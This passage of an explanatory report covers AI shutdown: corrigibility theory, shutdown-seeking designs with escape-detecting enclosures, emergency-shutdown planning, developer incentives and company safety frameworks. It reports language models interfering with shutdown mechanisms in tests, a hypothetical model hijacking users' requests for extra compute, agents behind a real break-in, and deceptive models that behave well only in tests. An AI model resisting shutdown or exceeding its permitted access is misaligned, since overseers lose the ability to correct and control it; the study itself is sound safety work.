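The last requirement also covers any new AI systems the machine builds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a machine without these qualities to an employee who can't be corrected and uses legal technicalities or manipulation to avoid dismissal.

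The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating the machine for shutdown, an approach called utility indifference. If someone presses the button, the machine receives exactly the reward it expected to earn by carrying on. It then has nothing to gain by resisting, even if its goal is wrong, because the compensation is based on its own estimate.

The compensation for shutdown has to be exact. Carey shows that a machine with a very large reward for shutdown will shut down even when it is working properly, and so do no useful work. With exact compensation, the faulty machine in his example accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it even slightly worse off. But a tiny gain from using the button's parts for something else is enough to make it avoid the button, because its options are otherwise equal. For the same reason, it has no incentive to repair a broken button or to give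 one to the machines it builds.

Carey also considers a version that keeps the machine indifferent between reaching the button and avoiding it. Its choice would then often be undefined. A designer could let the human break ties, but the machine would be indifferent whenever shutdown was possible, so the human would end up making every decision for it.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later defined a form of corrigibility that they call shutdown instructability. They proved that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. They also analysed four algorithms and, according to Garber and colleagues, identified conditions under which these guarantee some of the properties designers want.

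### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley asked how far the difficulty extends beyond particular designs. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about the consequences of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

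An agent could avoid this result by having no preference either way. But *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises Thornley's second theorem as showing that an agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. A third theorem concerns agents that will give something up to influence whether the button is pressed.

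Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, meaning that it can't rank some pairs of outcomes. The agent may prefer five coins to three if both runs last ten steps, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run, however many coins each would bring.

Having no preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds £10 to the salary, but an extra £10 won't sway someone who can't rank a career as a nurse against one as a violinist. This insensitivity to small gains is the advantage over utility indifference, where a tiny gain from the button's parts was enough to change the machine's behaviour.

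Thornley has also worked with Carissa Cullen and colleagues on training agents this way. According to Thorstad, their agents move around a small grid, collect coins, and can press a button that lengthens the run. The training reward encourages them to vary how long their runs last. The researchers measure the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is how evenly an agent chooses among the available lengths. With two lengths, the score is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects within the length it has chosen. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

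Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run 100. An ordinary agent lengthens the run and collects 100. A neutral agent does so only half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness because it collects everything available in each run. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be richer if he hadn't paid. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

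Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Some of the loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that cared about the other 99 coins would also have a reason to stop people from ending its run early. The design removes that motive, at least in these small grids, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to repair its button. Success in a grid is also weak evidence that the same training would work on a frontier model.

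### Agents that aim at shutdown

Thornley's first theorem implies that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to bring it about. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, 2025) and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) propose using this tendency by making shutdown the AI's main goal. The AI would do useful work only because it can't reach that goal directly. Goldstein and Robinson also discuss offering the AI access to its shutdown button as a reward for completing tasks.

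Conitzer proposes an AI whose primary goal is to shut itself down and whose secondary goal is to help people. The AI sits inside two nested enclosures, with the shutdown button between them. The outer enclosure is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability the builders would find alarming is enough to get out. If they worry about uncontrolled internet access, for example, they can set up a public web page that opens the inner enclosure as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI about the page. An AI that gains such access will visit the page and shut itself down before doing anything else. An AI that can't get out will help people instead.

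This design could stop an AI that turns out to be more capable than its developer expected, even if nobody has noticed the difference. Conitzer sketches a proof and lists its assumptions. Every dangerous ability must have a weaker precursor that opens the inner enclosure. Developers must test a system at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one. The AI must then press the button immediately, and the developers must stop building stronger systems.

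He regards these assumptions as strong. An AI that wants to shut down might delay while it prepares, create other AI systems to ensure the shutdown happens, or cause enormous damage to bring it about. People might also come to depend on an AI that works well for years and then finds its way out. Although the AI can shut down without the developer's permission, the developer could then strengthen the inner enclosure and restart it, repeating this until the safeguard no longer worked.

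### Putting the instruction before the task

Benavoli and colleagues include the shutdown instruction in the game. They first suppose that the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task, so the machine adds the two values. If being off has a fixed value of 50, the machine will switch itself off whenever the remaining work is worth less than 50, even if she has told it to stay on, and will keep working whenever the work is worth more, even if she has told it to stop. No fixed value makes the machine both useful and easy to shut down.

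One design makes the value of shutting down depend on the human's instruction, so that being off is better if she says "shut down" and staying on is better if she doesn't. It also ranks the instruction above the task. The machine considers how well an option does the task only when choosing among options that respect the instruction, so no amount of work can outweigh an order to stop.

In their model this satisfies all of Thornley's requirements, but they concede that such preferences would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of human choices. Strict priority is also a problem when outcomes are uncertain, because almost any act slightly changes the chance that the machine will miss an order. A machine that puts orders first would have to choose whichever act minimized that chance, however little work it got done.

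The paper also identifies a problem with a common way of training language models. Developers show people two answers and ask which is better, without letting them say they can't compare them. People forced to choose may pick at random and later reverse themselves. A machine that learns from these choices will underestimate how reliable its users are, and so will have less reason to defer to them.

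### Thorstad's case that the problem is overstated

Thorstad accepts that an AI system might resist shutdown in some situations, but he questions whether anyone has shown that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when it was about to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent). Arguments that AI threatens humanity often assume that building such an agent is hard, because otherwise people could turn a dangerous system off.

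The usual argument is that an agent needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can have many goals, and that some, such as respect for human wishes, may weigh against staying on. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the things an agent might want. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about which goals future agents will have and how much weight they will give each one.

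He answers Thornley with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The command changes the dog's preference. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, and a request changes the agent's situation in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that wants good outcomes may now prefer to stop. Second, an agent that respects human wishes will care whether it is defying an order, which violates Thornley's assumption that tampering with the button doesn't matter in itself.

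Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations that their training didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training. For each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, there are others, just as likely, that favour continuing. The more places the agent could go on to and keep revisiting, the less likely it is to choose shutdown. Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible for modern AI, because it generalises from what it has learned. For example, a model that has learned not to steal an ordinary snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it hasn't seen one before.

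Tests since 2025 have found that some leading language models sometimes interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, occasionally even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Thorstad cautions against inferring too much from the most thorough of these studies, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, because nothing important was at stake, the study used a single kind of task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one of thirteen models. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer. Several of the models in Schlatter's study date from 2025, so its results are also weak evidence about whether current models resist shutdown.

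Thorstad worries that developers who overestimate the problem will adopt remedies that make their systems much less useful, as he thinks neutrality training does.

Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that future systems will resist shutdown. But his answer to Thornley assumes, as the off-switch game does, that a request to stop is evidence of harm, so it has the same weaknesses as that game. Carey's faulty machine also receives a request, and dismisses it as a mistake. Thorstad would reply that his opponents have to show that real systems will be so badly confused. That is a fair demand in a debate about whether AI will destroy humanity, but a developer promising an emergency shutdown needs it to work even when the model has a fault that nobody has found. Many emergencies would also be far less serious than a catastrophe, and the less that is at stake, the less a request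 to stop should change a confident agent's mind.

### Is uncertainty enough?

Uncertainty alone doesn't give a machine a reason to accept shutdown. Carey's faulty machine and the paperclip maker are both uncertain, but neither allows for the possibility that the order to stop is right. To have a reason to accept shutdown, a machine must aim at what is good for people, allow that its planned act might be harmful, and expect the person at the switch to recognise the harm more reliably than it can. Programmers can try to build in all of this, but they can't check it against mistakes they haven't thought of.

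A developer that runs a model on its own computers can use an outside switch, such as OpenAI's Control Room, rather than rely on the model having reasons to allow shutdown. This works even if the model is certain it should keep running, provided it can't tamper with the switch or move its work elsewhere.

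## The 2023 proposal for emergency shutdown and the problem of keeping the promise

A switch outside the model works only if someone at the developer decides to use it. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a plan to prepare developers for that decision. They modelled it on how security teams respond to computer break-ins.

### From blocking one user to stopping the model

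The plan assumes that tests before release will miss some dangers. A model may behave differently once it interacts with other systems, and a deceptive one might behave well only during tests. Users can also make a released model more capable by connecting it to new tools. In one of the plan's hypothetical scenarios, a company lets users send more requests per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then lifts it again some months later.

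That company solves its problem without withdrawing the model. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of response, which developers can combine:

- restricting users, by blocking some or by serving only an approved list;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- reducing what the model can do, for example by filtering out dangerous answers;
- ruling out some uses, such as high-stakes applications or web browsing;
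- shutting the model down, possibly with a ban on bringing it back until independent reviewers agree.

The developer does most of the work before anything goes wrong. It lists possible threats and sets a threshold for each. For biological weapons, the threshold might be clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. If that threshold were crossed, the developer would call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model. The developer writes down who decides what, and staff train with this plan. O'Brien and colleagues also ask developers to consider sharing the authority to stop a deployment, as Toyota does by letting any production worker pull a cord to halt the line.

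In the proposal's main shutdown scenario, a model with internet access has been public for a week when a user asks it to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the copy working on this intercepts other people's requests, replaces them with pieces of its own task, and reads the answers. By two in the morning, about 15 per cent of all answers are unrelated to the question, rising to 30 per cent an hour later. When users mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By five o'clock, the security team knows that somebody is hijacking requests, but not who. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down completely. The team discovers only later that the model itself was responsible.

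The scenario makes the decision easier than it might be, because the fault is obvious and the person deciding has written instructions and no revenue target. A more ambiguous warning would probably go to the chief executive, who has a revenue target to meet.

O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers may be unwilling to withdraw a model that many other products depend on. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. They suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to make developers willing to withdraw a model once many products do.

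### The developer's calculation

A simple model shows how a developer can take a danger seriously and still decide against a shutdown. The figures are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let p be the probability that the model causes a disaster if it keeps running, H the harm the disaster would do, s the share of that harm the developer would bear, and C what a shutdown would cost the developer. A developer that considers only its own losses shuts down if

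s × p × H > C

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of $100bn of harm unless the developer withdraws the model for three weeks to repair it. The expected harm is $5bn, of which the developer would bear a tenth, or $0.5bn, through compensation and lost business. The model earns $1bn a week, and a fallback model would keep 70 per cent of that revenue, so the shutdown would cost the developer 30 per cent of $3bn, or $0.9bn. This is more than its own expected loss from the harm, so the developer leaves the model running.

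Society would be better off if the developer shut the model down. If the shutdown also cost users $2bn, the total cost would be $2.9bn, still well below the $5bn of expected harm. Society gains from a shutdown once the probability of disaster exceeds 2.9 per cent, but the developer gains only above 9 per cent. When the probability is between those two figures, the developer keeps running a model that it should withdraw.

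A penalty for running the model could close the gap. It would have to exceed $0.4bn if the developer were certain to pay it, or $0.8bn if the chance of paying were only 50%.

| | With the fallback model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected loss from the disaster | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Developer's cost of shutting down | $0.9bn | $3bn |
| Probability of disaster above which it shuts down | 9% | 30% |
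| Penalty needed if enforcement is certain | $0.4bn | $2.5bn |
| Penalty needed if enforcement is an even chance | $0.8bn | $5bn |

The calculation assumes that the shutdown removes the danger completely and that no customer leaves permanently for a rival. Permanent customer losses would raise C. The calculation also leaves out conscience. Executives who care about the victims for their own sake will act as if s were higher, and if that higher value is above 18 per cent, they will shut the model down even without a penalty.

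### Customers on the flood plain

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that governments face the same time inconsistency as the parent who threatens to cancel a trip to the sea. In one of their examples, a government would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. People who foresee this build on the plain, and the government pays for the dams. If they had been sure it would refuse, they would have built somewhere else.

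A business that builds a product on a frontier model faces a similar choice. If it expects the developer to keep a promise to shut down, it has a reason to keep a second model ready. If it expects the developer to give in, it can save the money. When the danger appears, many customers then have no alternative, which gives the developer a good reason not to shut down.

Even an official who counted everyone's losses would face this problem. Without a fallback, the shutdown costs the developer $3bn and users at least $2bn, together at least as much as the expected harm, so the official would have no reason to order it. Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would therefore not be enough, because customers also have to believe in the shutdown early enough to prepare for it.

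According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the case for fixed rules looked weak before 1977, because a decision-maker who was free to choose could always do what a good rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott answered that people act on what they expect the decision-maker to do later, so the freedom to choose later can do damage now, even if the decision-maker is well-meaning and fully informed. They recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when someone breaks them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change.

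### A machine that defers to its developer

In the off-switch game, a single human presses the switch when the machine's action would harm her. At a company, the person at the switch may instead be comparing $0.5bn with $0.9bn, so a model that defers perfectly to that person could still run throughout the emergency.

Anthropic's published rules forbid its models from resisting shutdown, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), and Microsoft AI proposed the same constraint for its own models in September 2026. Such rules govern how a model responds when someone tries to shut it down, but they don't give the developer a reason to do so.

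Suppose a machine wanted what was best for society and agreed with the developer about the 5 per cent. It would expect society to lose $2.1bn if it kept running, and it would expect the developer to let it run. Its best move of the three in the off-switch game would be to switch itself off. A machine that wanted what was best for the developer would keep running, because it would calculate that running was worth $0.4bn. Customers might not buy a model that could decide to leave the market, and a model that trusts its own judgement over its developer's is dangerous if it is wrong. If people are to keep control of the decision, the promise has to change the developer's incentives instead.

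### Reputation and contracts

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains how people can bind themselves by changing their own incentives. A buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. Breaking his word would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than he thinks the house is worth, so his claim has become true. A developer in the example above would similarly have to arrange to lose more than $0.4bn if it broke its promise.

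The developer could stake its reputation on the promise, but Schelling notes that this works only if other people can see both the promise and the outcome. The evidence of danger may never leave the company, and outsiders would notice nothing unusual if executives decided against a shutdown. If only half of broken promises come to light, each one that does must cost the developer more than $0.8bn in lost business to deter it from breaking its word.

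The audience must also want the promise kept. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking such a promise if the country seemed to benefit. An AI developer's customers might be just as forgiving, since in the illustration they lose $2bn if the developer keeps its word and shuts the model down.

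Patell and Guest also describe two ways a promise can weaken over time, both of which could apply to a company. First, the stakes may grow until a penalty fixed in dollars is too small to matter. If the developer's revenue rose to $3bn a week and the danger stayed the same, the shutdown would cost it $2.7bn and the penalty would have to exceed $2.2bn. Second, the people in charge may change their minds or be replaced, and a new chief executive may not feel bound by what the last one said.

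O'Brien and colleagues warn that a customer contract may guarantee a minimum uptime, which would put pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model. They recommend that contracts include exceptions for emergencies, allow the developer to restrict the model, and require safety-critical customers to have a fallback. These clauses permit a shutdown and make it cheaper, but they don't oblige the developer to carry one out. A contract could require the developer to pay customers if it failed to shut down the model, but many customers would rather keep the service than enforce that clause.

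### Bonds, insurance and trustees

A developer could deposit $1bn with an outside party and forfeit it if the model kept running after an agreed warning sign. That would be more than enough to make shutting down the better choice for the developer. But the outside party can agree to cancel the arrangement, a weakness Schelling saw in his own example. Suppose the holder of the bond keeps any forfeited money. If it insists on the terms, the developer shuts down and the holder receives nothing. If it accepts $0.2bn to release the developer from the terms, both gain and the public still faces the danger. The bond therefore needs a holder who cannot profit from a private deal. Schelling suggests that firms might specialise in holding such commitments and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Spreading the bond among many holders would also make a deal harder to arrange.

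Insurance can make a developer more or less willing to shut down a model, depending on what it covers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could form a club, like those in which shipowners pool large losses, to cover part of a member's loss when it has to withdraw a model. If the club paid half of the $0.9bn, the shutdown would cost the developer $0.45bn, less than its expected loss from the disaster, so it would choose to shut down. The club would need rules to prevent members from taking advantage of one another, for instance by releasing models carelessly because the others would share the loss.

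Insurance against the disaster itself would have the opposite effect. Schelling remarks that a driver who is insured against everything has no incentive to avoid an accident. If an insurer paid the developer's whole share of the harm, s would fall to zero and the developer would have no financial reason to shut down. The insurer would then need the right to demand a shutdown as a condition of cover.

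A developer could also give the decision to a trustee who doesn't share in its revenue. Schelling describes agents whose instructions nobody can change in time, or whose incentives differ from those of the people they represent. Vaccine trials already have a similar arrangement, in which the company must tell an independent safety board when a participant falls ill, and either the board or the company can pause the trial. A trustee with instructions to count everyone's losses would compare $5bn with $2.9bn and stop the model. The trustee needs such instructions because one whom people blame only for disasters will stop too often. The developer must also be unable to dismiss the trustee during the emergency.

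The trustee would need to see what the developer's staff see. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. This would help with the evidence, but it would not by itself give anyone the authority to stop a model.

Giving the authority to many people doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, either. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived, and the man died ten days later. Developers that adopt Toyota's cord would be wise to also make a specific person responsible for pulling it.

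### Triggers, drills and fallback models

A promise to shut down a model is easier to check if it specifies exactly what would trigger the shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls promises of this form "if-then commitments" and describes them as a key part of developers' safety frameworks. Vague promises are easier to escape because, as Schelling observes, people who want to abandon a commitment look for a new interpretation under which they never broke it. In the xAI framework quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company said only that it "may" shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", wording that could let an executive keep almost any model running.

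The burden of proof also matters. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. Such a model would be covered by a promise to shut down unless the developer can rule the danger out, but not by a promise to shut down once somebody proves the danger. Under the first promise, the people who wanted to keep the model running would have to produce the evidence.

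Some triggers could work automatically. Schelling compares commitments to the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff from threats because they cannot open the vault early. An automatic shutdown would similarly protect a security team from its own executives, provided the executives couldn't order someone to disable it.

Rehearsals would show whether a shutdown works. *Beyond Training* looked for vendors with documented procedures for slowing a service, suspending a customer, retiring a model and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe, and found four that offered them in part. A documented procedure can still fail if something depends on the model without anyone knowing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore proposes that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. If one appears, the AI must stop any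 work that affects safety until a shutdown is possible again. Moving all users to the fallback model for an hour could reveal such dependencies.

In the illustration, that hour would cost the developer less than $2m, compared with $0.9bn for the real shutdown. A drill is therefore good evidence that a developer can stop its model, but weak evidence that it would do so in an emergency. Drills may be more valuable for their effect on customers. A business whose product fails during a drill has an immediate reason to arrange a fallback, so the developer would have fewer unprepared customers in a real shutdown.

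Better fallback models may do more than any penalty to make a developer keep its promise. If the fallback kept 85 per cent of revenue instead of 70, the developer would lose $0.45bn from a shutdown and would shut the model down without being forced to. But the fallback is an older model and may have the same fault. In the night-time scenario, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would also hijack requests. When the danger is hardest to understand, a developer in this position has to bear the cost shown in the right-hand column of the table.

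### The case against a rigid promise

At a 5 per cent probability of disaster, nineteen out of twenty shutdowns will turn out to have been unnecessary. Twenty shutdowns would cost society $58bn and prevent an expected $100bn of harm, so the policy would still be right. But people would see a long series of false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many begin to assume the next one is false too. They propose setting a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

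A developer also has to set its shutdown triggers before it understands the danger. O'Brien and colleagues stress that catastrophic risks from AI have no direct precedents and that the technology changes quickly, so any list of triggers will have gaps. They want people to be able to order a shutdown even when no trigger has been met. This discretion doesn't weaken the promise, because it only adds occasions for stopping.

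Letting developers decide not to shut down a model is harder to defend, but there are reasons to allow it. A filter may be enough to deal with a problem and cause far less disruption. A shutdown can itself hurt people, just as an escalator can when it stops suddenly. And security teams sometimes leave intruders alone for a while to learn who they are and how to keep them out, which an automatic shutdown would prevent.

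Kydland and Prescott's argument is compatible with this kind of flexibility. A rule can specify in advance what to do in many circumstances, so a developer that responds to new evidence as its rule provides is keeping its promise. It breaks the promise if the evidence is what it expected but it abandons the rule because the consequences have become harder to accept. Outsiders may not be able to tell these cases apart, and no rule covers evidence that nobody imagined. Kydland and Prescott would also let rules change quickly in emergencies. Every decision about an emergency shutdown falls under that exception, so a developer that can declare an emergency on its own has hardly bound itself.

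### Stopping first and investigating afterwards

A developer could promise to stop at the first serious warning and then investigate whether the danger is real. Suppose the investigation takes three days and is always right. In nineteen cases out of twenty, the model returns after three days, which costs the developer about $0.13bn with the fallback. In the remaining case, it stays off for the full three weeks, which costs $0.9bn. The average cost is about $0.17bn, well below the developer's expected loss of $0.5bn from the disaster, so the developer would choose to stop even without a penalty.

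This remains true as long as the investigation takes no more than about eleven days, or about two and a half days without a fallback. Real investigations may be slower and less certain. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI needed days just to discover that its own agents were responsible.

The developer's original incentive also returns once the model is off, because ending the investigation early saves money. O'Brien and colleagues suggest banning a restart before an independent review, which would take that decision away from the developer. But reviews can be slow. When AstraZeneca paused a trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue. In the illustration, a developer that expected the review to take more than eleven days would again prefer not to stop the model.

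## Company safety frameworks and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

AI developers have already promised in writing to hold back models that are too dangerous. The promise with the most signatories is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a May 2024 AI summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each agreed to set thresholds above which it would consider the risk from a model intolerable. "In the extreme", they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

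The promise is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. It arguably covers withdrawing a model that people already use, since a company that keeps serving a model is still deploying it in the ordinary sense, but it includes no procedure or deadline for withdrawal. The signatories agreed to work out the details in safety frameworks and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

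Most of these frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The "if" is usually an ability, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The "then" is a set of safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers and protection against theft of the weights. A developer that finds the ability in a new model has to delay release until the safeguards are in place, but delay isn't enough when the model is already on the market.

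### What happens to a model already in use

Anthropic used to have the clearest policy on shutting down a deployed model. Version 2.2 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect in May 2025. It allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds or if stronger safeguards were in place. If Anthropic found that a model needed safeguards it couldn't supply straight away, it promised to reduce the risk by quicker means, such as blocking certain answers or using a weaker model for a dangerous subject. If that wasn't enough, it would withdraw the model and serve one below the threshold until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic expected to need this last step rarely.

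The promise had no fixed deadline. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, judged whether the quicker measures were good enough.

Version 3.0 replaced this text on 24 February 2026 and contains no rule for withdrawing a released model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish regular reports on its deployed models and explain whether their benefits justify their risks. Anthropic doesn't promise to withdraw a model if they don't, though it would be awkward to report that and keep the model running. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even where none of its commitments applies. A pause in deployment could include withdrawing a model, but a promise only to consider a pause is hard to break.

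The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with a "High" ability, and even during development if the ability was "Critical". An internal advisory group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and a board committee oversaw them. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a body within the company to accept a written argument for a model's safety before general release. To address dangers found later, Google also planned to revisit that argument after release and strengthen the safeguards where necessary, but this plan did not oblige it to withdraw the model.

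In its February 2025 framework, Meta said more bluntly that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold and would not release one that reached the next threshold down. Both measures apply before release, which made sense because Meta published the weights of its main models at the time and could not have recalled them. Of these four companies, only xAI mentioned shutting down a running system in response to catastrophic danger, and it said just that it "may" do so. None of the four set a deadline for taking a dangerous model offline.

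Several developers also reserved the right to relax their rules if a rival didn't follow similar ones. OpenAI's conditions were the most detailed. It could lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it first had to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Meta's threshold itself depended on other developers' models. A Meta model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it would no longer meet the threshold once a competitor's model could do the same harm.

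### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the safeguards caught up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

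The pledge mainly concerned models that didn't exist yet. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that business partners would keep access to the models they already had, so a pause would not affect existing revenue. If a deployed model proved more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses amounted to an emergency. It expected that in most cases it wouldn't have to withdraw the model.

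In October 2024 Anthropic made the policy more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also admitted some small breaches from the first year, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the danger minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

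In May 2025, Anthropic took its first expensive step by introducing its ASL-3 safeguards, designed mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It hadn't established that its models could give that much help, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In the same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard with a new footnote, so that it no longer had to be able to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model weights. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

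In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What replaced the pledge

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, the policy recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that neither malicious employees nor even a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the same models, Anthropic itself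 plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and report the results.

Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic was moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Setting goals in the Roadmap can clearly lead to finished work,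 but if Anthropic misses one, it has to explain why in its next Risk Report and can keep releasing models in the meantime.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They describe the dangers it has looked for, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues step by step that harm from models with hidden bad aims is unlikely, then lists ways the argument could be wrong. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a report gives outsiders much more to dispute than a bare statement that a model is safe, but it is less useful in an emergency that develops over hours.

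The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the same risk anyway. Anthropic set up the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to protect its public mission. The trust resembles the independent trustee who could decide on a shutdown without considering revenue, except that others can overrule it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and has followed the policy closely, interprets the company's stock-market filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together.

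Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete text and publish their criticism. Later versions of the policy let the trust demand a review and veto the choice of reviewers. But the reviewers can only comment, and they get the report, with 30 days to respond, after the chief executive has approved it.

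Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix. The company calls them "high-level and limited", and each depends on what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
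| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it does |
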